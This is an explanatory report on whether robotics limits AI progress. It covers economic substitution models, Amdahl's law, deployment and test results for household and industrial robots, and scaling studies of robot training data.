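# Robotics as a bottleneck for AI, and whether AI can speed up robotics

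## What it means for robotics to be a bottleneck

Robotics is the branch of engineering that deals with machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. Factories have used robots for decades, but most of these follow a script. For example, an arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, in a workspace that engineers arranged around it. An autonomous robot must perceive a scene that may differ from the last one, choose an action and carry it out without a person controlling it. Much of that is a job for artificial intelligence (AI), but robots' ability to handle objects has not improved as fast as AI has.

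AI has improved very quickly at work done on a computer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades software tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model on METR's list in January 2026 succeeded about half the time at five-hour tasks. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new figure as about a working week. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from a research group's own work, none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

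Most adults can clean a kitchen without much difficulty. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the field and found no robot that could load the dishwasher, put the clean things away and wipe the surfaces, though several could do one of these. Robots have improved since then. In June, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) described a machine that cleared a table and loaded a dishwasher in a model apartment, with a first batch of 100 entering household tests. In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported on a French robot that did nothing but fold towels through an 18-hour shift, with 99.5% success and at 68% of a human worker's pace.

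### Three claims under one word

People who call robotics a bottleneck may mean any of three things:

- Robots lag, so AI cannot yet do most physical work.
- The lag limits how much AI can change the economy.
- The lag limits AI itself, because better AI needs data, experiments, chips or electricity that only physical work can supply.

The different senses of "bottleneck" are easy to confuse, but robotics can be a bottleneck in one sense and not in another. Robots could stay clumsy for years without slowing the economy much if businesses substitute computer work for physical work. Their clumsiness could also slow the economy without slowing AI research if people keep building the data centres.

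The claim about capability is the easiest to check, and it mostly concerns manipulation, the handling of objects. Robots that only have to get from place to place do far better, and already deliver meals in several cities and inspect equipment under the sea. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to how much small errors matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. They also find that success rarely transfers to objects, places or tasks absent from the training data. Still, the lag can shrink quickly for some tasks. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of one set of household challenges admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that putting a key in a lock would require a sense of force.

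The economic claim turns on how well computer work can stand in for physical work. An analysis by the research group Epoch AI starts from remote work, meaning work that a person could do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. A language model labelled the tasks in a large US database of occupations, and about 34% came out as remote. To estimate what would happen if AI did all of them, the analysis uses a standard formula for output:

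Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of all other work, α sets the weight of remote work, and A is a general productivity factor. The effect of adding remote work depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. Plentiful remote work can make up for scarce physical work when σ is above 1, but the scarce kind limits total output when σ is below 1. Multiplying the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 raises US output more than tenfold when σ is 10, and roughly doubles it when σ is 0.5.

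Epoch AI favours a high σ, partly because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began to work from home. But the pandemic may be a poor test. Office workers kept doing their tasks from home, and farms, warehouses and hospitals kept people on site, so the episode reveals little about an economy with abundant remote work and too few physical workers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ below 1 instead. In their model every task is a "weak link", so if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. When they fit the model to the history of US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates the idea with computers. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s,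 but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Robots would not help with weak links that aren't physical, such as his example of deciding which hypothesis to test.

The claim that robotics is a bottleneck for AI itself is the most speculative. Robotics might hold AI back because models need experience of the physical world that text and video lack, because research has to wait for laboratory experiments that somebody must carry out, or because AI runs on chips and electricity, which come from factories, mines and power stations. But the software results of 2026 came from systems without bodies, so much progress evidently doesn't need robots. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which is not. Building chip plants is probably bottleneck work, while folding towels is probably supplementary. If so, robots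 don't need to be good at housework to remove the constraint that matters for AI, and being good at it wouldn't be enough.

### The parts of a robot system

Suppose a robot has to put a dirty mug in a dishwasher. Its body consists of a frame, joints and some kind of hand, often a gripper with two fingers. Actuators, such as the motor in each joint, produce motion and force. Its sensors include cameras that show the mug and encoders that measure the angles of the arm's joints. Some robots can also measure force or touch.

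A robot's policy links its sensors to its actuators. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as the controller that maps what the robot currently observes to its next motor command. Observations may include camera images, joint angles, force readings and an instruction in words. The policy runs in a loop. When a robot reaches for a mug, for example, its arm moves a little, its view of the mug changes slightly, and the policy computes a new command from the new view. Many recent policies output a short sequence of commands at once. In current research the policy is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

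A planner works more slowly and sets out the steps of a task: open the door, pull out the rack, fetch the mug, close the door. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives examples of planning outside a laboratory, such as working out which jars to move first when the spice the robot needs is behind them, or changing the plan when a bolt sticks. Some robots use one network for both jobs. Where the planner is separate, it can be an ordinary language model. The robot maker Figure, for example, has connected its machines to OpenAI's models for this purpose.

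This division of labour partly explains the lag. A better language model can make a better planner almost at once, because the knowledge that a mug goes upside down in the top rack appears in plenty of text. How hard to grip a wet handle is rarely written down, so a policy has to learn it from another source.

### How a policy learns

The simplest source of training data is a person operating the robot. In teleoperation, the person controls the robot from a distance, perhaps with a headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Some home robots still do their chores this way, so when a robot appears to do well, a person may be controlling it. For training, the operator repeats the task hundreds of times, according to Scientific American. In imitation learning, engineers then adjust the policy's weights until it reproduces the operator's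 command in each recorded situation.

A robot trained by imitation can compound its own small errors, a well-known weakness that Luo and colleagues illustrate with a robot trying to grasp an object. The training recordings cover only the situations the operator got into, and a good operator rarely gets into trouble. If the gripper drifts slightly to one side, the policy may receive a view that no recording covers. Its next command is then likely to be a little worse, which moves the robot further from the recorded situations. A common remedy is to have a person watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. The corrections become new training data from exactly the situations where the robot needed correction.

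Reinforcement learning trains a robot using scores instead of examples. Each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for a firm grasp and 0 for anything else, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In principle this can produce a policy better than any teacher. But it needs many attempts, and on a real robot each one takes time, wears the machine and leaves a scene that has to be reset. Scoring is also harder than in a computer game, which has a built-in score, because a person, a hand-written check or another trained model has to judge whether a grasp succeeded. If those judgements are wrong, training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

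Many groups therefore train policies in simulation, where attempts are cheap and resets are instant. Simulators leave out some of the physics, particularly of contact between surfaces, so a policy may do worse on a physical robot than it did in simulation, a drop known as the sim-to-real gap. Another option is a world model, which learns to predict the result of an action, such as the next camera image. The robot can use it to compare possible actions or to practise on predicted outcomes. But the recordings used to train a world model limit its accuracy, and a policy may learn actions that work only because the model's predictions are wrong.

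All of these methods work better from a good starting point, which vision-language-action models are meant to provide. Developers begin with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect images with words from a large stock of both, and train it on robot recordings to output actions. The resulting model takes in a camera image and an instruction like "put the mug in the rack" and produces arm movements. Pretraining gives the model a broad knowledge of objects and language, so the robot data doesn't need to teach it what a mug is. But pretraining can't provide much experience of force and motion, and no internet-sized archive of that experience exists.

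Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a large pretrained model. Some use models trained on images and text, while others use models trained on video, simulation or big collections of robot recordings. For the best results on hard tasks, they still train further on data from the task itself. General-purpose models can also supervise the policy, which is the model that controls the robot. Anthropic finds that newer models are better at recognising when an action the policy proposes will fail.

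### How much faster can AI make the work?

AI can already write a robot's software, and it may soon run much of the research on robots. To judge how far that would speed things up, the useful tool is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs that run partly in parallel. Let a project take one unit of time, and let a share p of it become s times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p/s. The whole project therefore speeds up by

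1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If work on a screen makes up 60% of a robot project (an invented value for p) and AI makes that work ten times faster, the speedup for the whole project is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if the screen work were instant, the speedup would be only 2.5. Real values of p are hard to find, and most of the disagreement about AI and robotics could be restated as a disagreement about p.

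Luo and colleagues explain why the physical share of the work is hard to reduce. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and revises code with little human help, needs only some computing to test a new version of a program, and can usually restore the old version if the new one fails. Testing a new version of a robot policy also takes robot time, resets and supervision, and it wears the hardware. Restoring the old software does not repair a broken gripper. Speeding up the work done on computers could even lengthen the wait for robots, because more ideas would need testing on the same few machines.

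The share of the work that AI can speed up, p, can change. A better simulator raises p by moving trials from the workshop to the computer. Better-chosen experiments reduce the number of trials needed. A laboratory that can afford a hundred robots can run trials in parallel, which shortens the physical part even without AI. Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a project whose mix of physical and computational work stays fixed, but a large enough change in AI might well alter that mix.

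Amdahl's law also applies to the economic claim, because Epoch AI's output formula reduces to it when σ is 0.5. Here p is remote work's share of output, and s is the factor by which remote work grows. At a share of 34%, unlimited remote work would raise output by about half if no one changed jobs. Output doubles in Epoch AI's conservative scenario because Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into other work.

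### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Deployments and open tests are the best evidence of what robots can do now, under the conditions tested. Demonstration videos are much weaker evidence because, as Newman points out, a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot do. Training studies measure how the amount or kind of data affects success. They can show how fast policies improve, but the trend may not hold beyond the range tested. Measurements of hands, touch sensors and reaction times help distinguish hardware problems from policy problems, which matters because more data will not fix a weak motor.

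Arguments from principle can show that no law of nature keeps robots from doing physical work, but they can't show when robots will do it. For the speed of progress, the most informative experiments are those in which AI agents program robots or run robot research, since they come closest to measuring p and s directly. So far these experiments have covered only small projects. Economic models can be used to calculate what would follow from a given σ, or from a given time for robots to build more robots, but any errors in those inputs carry over to the results. Forecasts and surveys record what informed people expect. They are worth consulting where there is no better evidence, as is currently the case for when a robot will be able to clean any kitchen.

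## What robots can do in deployment and in tests

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 concrete tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whether that was a humanoid, a fixed arm, a wheeled platform or a drone. They counted only robots that work autonomously. They used five grades:

- Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
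- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, and safely and well enough to be worth the money.

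| Area | Task | Grade, February 2026 | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned one type of plank, and a person drove the screws |
| Industry | Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Robots had plugged cables only into ports that are easy to reach |
| Industry | Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots were slow and had not shown success with new objects |
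| Industry | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A humanoid did it for an hour, slowly |
| Industry | Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Robots do this in working warehouses |
| Home | Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had learned a new recipe from a few examples |
| Home | Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and had not shown success with new plants |
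| Home | Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot did all three parts of the job |
| Home | Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had closed the bag |
| Home | Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Robots were reliable with towels and T-shirts, less so with jeans |
| Home | Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | One model worked in unfamiliar homes, often after several tries |
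| Navigation | Transport a person through a building | Pilot deployment | Self-driving wheelchairs carry passengers at Narita Airport |
| Navigation | Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Robots serve paying customers in small zones |
| Navigation | Maneuver underwater | Production deployment | Companies have used such vehicles for years |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot. Of the 11 tasks that centre on handling objects, only warehouse picking had.

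### Controlled or forgiving settings

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or where small errors do little harm. The sea is not controlled, but an underwater vehicle filming a pipeline can drift a little without spoiling the inspection. One such vehicle costs about $45,000 and works at depths of up to 300 metres. Warehouse robots have less room for error, since a crushed bag of sweets is a failure, but the owner can arrange the building to suit them.

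Amazon's Vulcan is a robot arm that picks goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles at close to human speed. But it works in a zone that people stay out of, can barely move from its spot, and requests human help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimate that such warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%, but these figures are not published measurements.

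Deployments like these can't explain why robots fail at other jobs. Vulcan's success depends on its policy, its gripper and the station around it, and a warehouse robot's sales record doesn't show how much each contributes. A deployment also doesn't indicate how soon others will follow, because a company buys a robot when it costs less than the alternative, and that depends on wages and safety rules as well as the robot's skill.

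The lack of transfer matters most in homes, which are uncontrolled and leave little room for error. A factory can give a robot the same part every day, but people buy new pans and move the furniture at home. By February, robots from the company Physical Intelligence could fold clothes and tidy rooms in homes that were not in their training data. But no one had tested how a kitchen robot copes with dried food, or with a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty. Several robots had put a key in a lock or earphones in their case, but always with familiar objects. Such a narrow skill has little commercial value, because a purpose-built machine with no autonomy will usually do a single fixed task better.

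### Reliability over long runs

Sustained runs are more informative than single successes, and the best of them involve very uniform objects. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help. It succeeded 99.4% of the time, which means about five failures. Its reported speed was roughly 60% of a person's, but it averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a person needs a full minute per napkin. The comparison may therefore overstate the robot's relative speed. DYNA's robot also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check.

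The robot maker Figure filmed one of its humanoids sorting parcels for an hour without a cut. The robot turned the parcels so that a scanner could read their barcodes, and it handled plastic packages more gently than cardboard boxes. It got about 95% of the parcels right and was roughly four times slower than an average worker.

The difference between 95% and 99.4% matters more in longer tasks. If a job takes n actions, each succeeds with probability q, and the robot cannot recover from a mistake, the job succeeds with probability q^n. A kitchen job that takes 50 actions would succeed about 8% of the time when q is 95%, 61% when q is 99%, and 95% when q is 99.9%. Real robots do somewhat better because they can often try again. Figure's robot, for example, recovered from most of its stumbles. But some mistakes, such as dropping a glass or burning dinner, can't be fixed by trying again.

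### Holson's challenge

The roboticist Benjie Holson, who told Scientific American that he had underestimated cameras and simple grippers, posted *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in September 2025. It lists 15 household tasks that he had performed himself. He thought that videos of robots folding laundry gave a misleading impression of progress, because laundry suits current methods. A robot folding a towel can use a simple pinch, can be off by one to three centimetres, and needs only a camera to check its grip. Holson therefore chose tasks that seemed to need more. For example, a self-closing door requires strong, well-directed force, and peeling an orange requires force and precision at the fingertips.

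The rules required an autonomous, general-purpose robot and a video at normal speed with no cuts. A robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He expected robots to complete the easiest tasks within a month or two and the hardest in a year or more, and he thought hanging up a dress shirt was three to ten years away. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds.

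In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented solutions to most of the remaining tasks. Scientific American counts 11 of the 15 as solved, including washing a greasy pan, spreading peanut butter and using a dog poop bag. The company trained its existing model further on each task, mostly with less than nine hours of new recordings. The robot failed the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules, and in the key task it picked the key up from a table instead of catching it in its hand.

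On average the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got through 72% of the steps. Holson's rules reward one good video, so a robot that fails half the time can still win a medal. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He also compared home robots with Waymo's driverless cars, which were on the roads in 2009, though Waymo did not sell him a ride until 2024. His challenge measured how long it took for a robot to do each task once, not the wait between that first success and a product, which for Waymo lasted 15 years.

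Holson responded with 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several need speed, which the first set did not, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail or throwing a yo-yo. Others need fine control of the fingers or the whole body, such as separating an egg yolk using the shell, turning to page 67 of a paperback the robot is holding, putting a duvet in its cover, or getting into a car and buckling the seat belt. As of August 2026, the page listed no winners. Some of the easier tasks may be completed soon, since Physical Intelligence's robots had already made beds, though not to Holson's specification. Four challenges from the first round also remained open when he posted the second: the dress shirt, the orange, a self-closing push door, and the key when it drops into one hand.

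### Results since February

In April, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported progress on transfer to tasks for which the company had collected no demonstrations. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a robot running the new model, also called π0.7, made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. The developers then trained a planner on the instructions from several coached attempts, and the robot did the task without a coach.

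When the developers searched the model's training data, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some recordings from a different kind of arm. The model probably combined these with general knowledge from images and text. That ability is still useful, because no one can record every appliance in every home.

In another test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never supplied any laundry data. It was about as reliable as expert human operators, who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience but were using those arms for the first time. The model also matched specialised versions at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. These results all come from the company's own tests. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other developers in a trial version of an online service, so outsiders can now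 run their own tests.

Google DeepMind released two robot models in the second half of the year. The first, Gemini Robotics 2, extended the company's control of humanoids from the upper body to the whole body, so a robot could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it away on a low shelf (Google DeepMind, 2026). But success rates depended heavily on the type of hand. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the rates for a humanoid with five-fingered hands: 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in, 44% for tying a trash bag and 32% for a task with a dustpan. Arms with simple two-finger grippers scored between 74% and 90% on picking up objects, sorting tools and making precise insertions.

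*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the second model in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, so a rate of 40% would become 52% to 80%. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives some individual results. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Gemini Robotics 2 had already scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the 0% on the dustpan task must come from a different model or set-up, and even scores reported by the same developer are hard to compare.

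The most practical test took place at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, with one model tracking the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlling the arms and hands (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real production line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). The small drop is encouraging because many demonstrations fail when they move from a test site to a working plant. But the 4% failure rate is far above the roboticists' estimate for warehouse picking, and the companies call the trial a proof of concept.

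These results would change few of the grades from February. Cooking has the strongest case for a higher grade. Rivière and Denain gave it the lowest grade partly because no robot had tried to learn a new dish by building on skills it already had. π0.7 has since used instructions to learn the unfamiliar task of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. That is much simpler than cooking pasta, but it arguably moves cooking up to "significant limits in lab". A robot has also tied a trash bag, a step that no robot had shown before, but its 44% success rate is too low to raise the grade for the whole task.

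Laundry probably keeps its earlier grade. The French robot that folded towels through an 18-hour shift confirms that machines can fold uniform items commercially, as DYNA had already shown, but household laundry also includes shirts and fitted sheets. Kitchen cleaning could get a higher grade if the Chinese humanoid that loaded a dishwasher in a model apartment does as well in its household tests. The Mercedes-Benz trial is closest to warehouse picking, which already had the top grade. The new part is that a general-purpose humanoid did the picking, on a production line built for people.

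### Why videos mislead, and what a good test reports

Most public evidence about robots comes from videos made by the companies that sell them. Even an unedited video can mislead, because a robot that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts, on average, to produce a flawless clip. Editing can also hide failures and slowness. Newman noticed a suspicious number of camera cuts in one impressive clip, and some bedroom-tidying videos run at up to ten times normal speed. Holson dropped the rule requiring videos to run at normal speed from his second challenge because companies would not follow it.

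Arranged scenes are harder to spot. Rivière and Denain found that the robot in the furniture video was lifting a final plank with purpose-built handles. A cooking robot received ingredients already peeled and cut. Another robot turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that particular lock. Some robots also have a person at the controls. A video of the home robot Neo watering plants does not appear to show autonomous work. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have run eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, but people had to take over in many unusual situations.

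A trustworthy test rules out these possibilities. The tester fixes the number of attempts in advance and reports every attempt, every human intervention and the time taken. The objects and rooms should not appear in the training data, or the report should say that they do. The definition of success also matters. After readers complained that some robots only waved a sponge around, Holson added a task in which the robot must clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

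The precision of a measured success rate depends on the number of attempts. The developers of the Mercedes-Benz trial did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A 96% success rate could mean one failure in 25 attempts or 100 failures in 2,500. In the first case, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, while in the second the range would be about 95% to 97%.

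Public competitions make it harder to hide failures. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in 2026, more than 40% of the events required full autonomy, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. Two robots ran the 100 metres in less than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, then slammed into a padded mat because they could not brake well. The 2025 winner took over 20 seconds. Earlier, in April 2026, a humanoid ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the human record. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) notes that the robot had a map of the course and a crew of handlers.

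The sprint times show how quickly robot bodies and balance control can improve when teams compete on a single measure. They are weak evidence about robots' ability to do housework, because a runner does not have to grip or identify objects. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at the Queensland University of Technology, expects useful humanoids to spend their time unloading trucks and stocking shelves.

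Independent tests of manipulation are rarer, because someone has to own the robots and reset the scene after every attempt. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a widely quoted finding from Stanford University's AI Index that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's failure rate on Holson's tasks was much lower, at 48%, but the company had trained its model separately for each task. Average results depend so much on which household tasks are chosen and how much preparation is allowed that no single number can serve as the success rate of home robots.

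RoboArena ranks robot policies against each other. Volunteers run two policies on the same task and judge which did better, and many such comparisons give each policy a rating like a chess player's. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this suits robotics because it keeps the number of expensive trials low. However, a ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough to use. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams have also begun to game the system by volunteering to judge policies and then leaving many of their assigned evaluations unfinished. The US standards agency NIST is helping to organise another set of public challenges, due at a humanoid robotics conference in California on 6–9 December, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

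## Training studies: how much robots learn from how much data

Language models learned from two sources of data that have no equivalent in robotics. The first was the enormous amount of text that people had already written for their own purposes, which developers could copy. Nobody had a reason to record the exact motions of people washing up or wiring a plug. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

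The second supply of training data is problems whose answers a computer can check immediately. A model can write a thousand versions of a program, run them all against tests and learn from the ones that pass. Proof checkers allow the same in mathematics. Physical tasks seldom have such a check. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to judge whether a robot had folded a sock in half. They used 200 human demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled robot attempts, but the classifier was still wrong 10–20% of the time.

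A robot that learns by trial and error also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail. Rewarding the robot only for finishing didn't work. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned the task in 50 hours of training, and 25 human demonstrations cut that to about six hours. A large collection of recorded demonstrations would therefore also make trial-and-error learning faster.

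### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data.

Round numbers give a similar result. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 238 words a minute would need about 790 million hours to read them all, or 90,000 years of reading nonstop.

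Goldberg remarked that a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years at current collection rates, but those rates can change. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording 20 hours a day, would produce 73 million hours of data a year and match the reading time in about 11 years.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a much shorter time. It aims for 2 trillion tokens, the size of an older language model's training set, and counts each camera frame as one useful token. At ten frames a second, one robot would need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and useless footage raises this to 70,000 years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. The estimate then assumes that simulation and video of people each increase the robot data tenfold. Together these cut the time a hundredfold, to 0.7 years. Multiplying the two factors makes no sense if simulation and video teach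 a robot much the same things, or if neither teaches it about contact between a gripper and an object. The post raises this problem itself.

Estimates can range from 100,000 years to a few months because nobody knows how an hour of action compares with an hour of reading as training data. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, few of them redundant. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, most of them almost identical to the one before. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on both images and text. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes an interview in which he said that the gap by this comparison was a factor of 10 to 100.

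Goldberg thinks robots may need more data than language models. He told 80,000 Hours that a sentence is a one-dimensional string of words, whereas the number of possible motions grows exponentially with the number of ways a body can move. This is true, but the number of possible sentences is also astronomical, and language models work well after training on a tiny fraction of them. How much data a robot needs depends on how much different motions have in common, which the number of possible motions doesn't measure.

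A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours and can usually learn a new manual task within minutes. At least one company already has several times that many hours of recordings. Human learning shows that much more efficient training methods are possible, but current methods may be far from them. Language models, for example, had to be trained on far more text than a 20-year-old has read.

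### How success grows with data

Varying only the training data and measuring how a robot's success changes is more informative. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained versions of a household policy on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct samples, so only the variety of locations differed. The researchers then tested the versions in mock homes that were absent from the training data, where the robots had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

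Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on recordings from the test homes. This is encouraging, since 104 is a small number of homes. It also suggests that the remaining failures weren't due to unfamiliar surroundings, so more homes wouldn't have helped much with those four chores.

But the recordings from homes were not enough by themselves. The team had only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other types of robot and captioned images from the web. Versions trained without this material did much worse, even when they had been trained on data from the test homes. Leaving out only the web data made no clear difference to performance on the chores, but it made performance worse when an instruction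 named an unfamiliar kind of object.

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. It tests policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations against policies that learned a single task from scratch. The study included 1,800 real-world trials, run in random order and scored by people who did not know which policy was running. Each policy usually got 50 attempts at each real task and 200 at each simulated one.

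Pretraining helped mainly by reducing the data needed for a new task. In simulation, a pretrained policy matched a single-task policy with less than 30% as many demonstrations. When a real robot laid a breakfast table, a pretrained policy with 15% as many demonstrations beat the single-task policy, which never completed the whole job. Pretraining also helped more when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the pretrained and then fine-tuned policy was clearly better than the single-task policy on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers altered the scene.

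Without fine-tuning on task-specific data, Toyota's pretrained policy did no better on the real tasks than the single-task policies, and on some it did worse. In a separate simulated experiment, progress on new tasks rose steadily with the amount of pretraining data, but the benefit was smaller when there were plenty of demonstrations of the task itself.

The startup Generalist has gone to a much larger scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a dataset of 270,000 hours, growing by 10,000 hours a week. The company pretrained models on different fractions of it, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next recorded action. The error followed a power law:

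L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1 (an invented value), each doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A power law therefore makes progress predictable, but the amount of data needed can still be very large. How much more data is needed depends on α and on how much the error has to fall before the robot is useful.

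A lower prediction error also doesn't necessarily mean a better robot, so Generalist ran blind tests on real robots. Success there rose with the amount of pretraining data too. Models with 1 billion parameters (weights) stopped improving as the data increased, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. So when a robot stops benefiting from more data, its model may be too small. Generalist also concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. That seems plausible given the π0.5 result, although the eight datasets in Generalist's published comparison differ by less than 5% in prediction error.

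By April 2026 the dataset had passed half a million hours, or 57 years. Generalist then compared its new model, GEN-1, with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The improvement from the first column to the second is good evidence for pretraining, because little else changed. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data, more computing power, better algorithms, practice through reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the model. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the data. Generalist acknowledges that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some jobs would need a higher rate.

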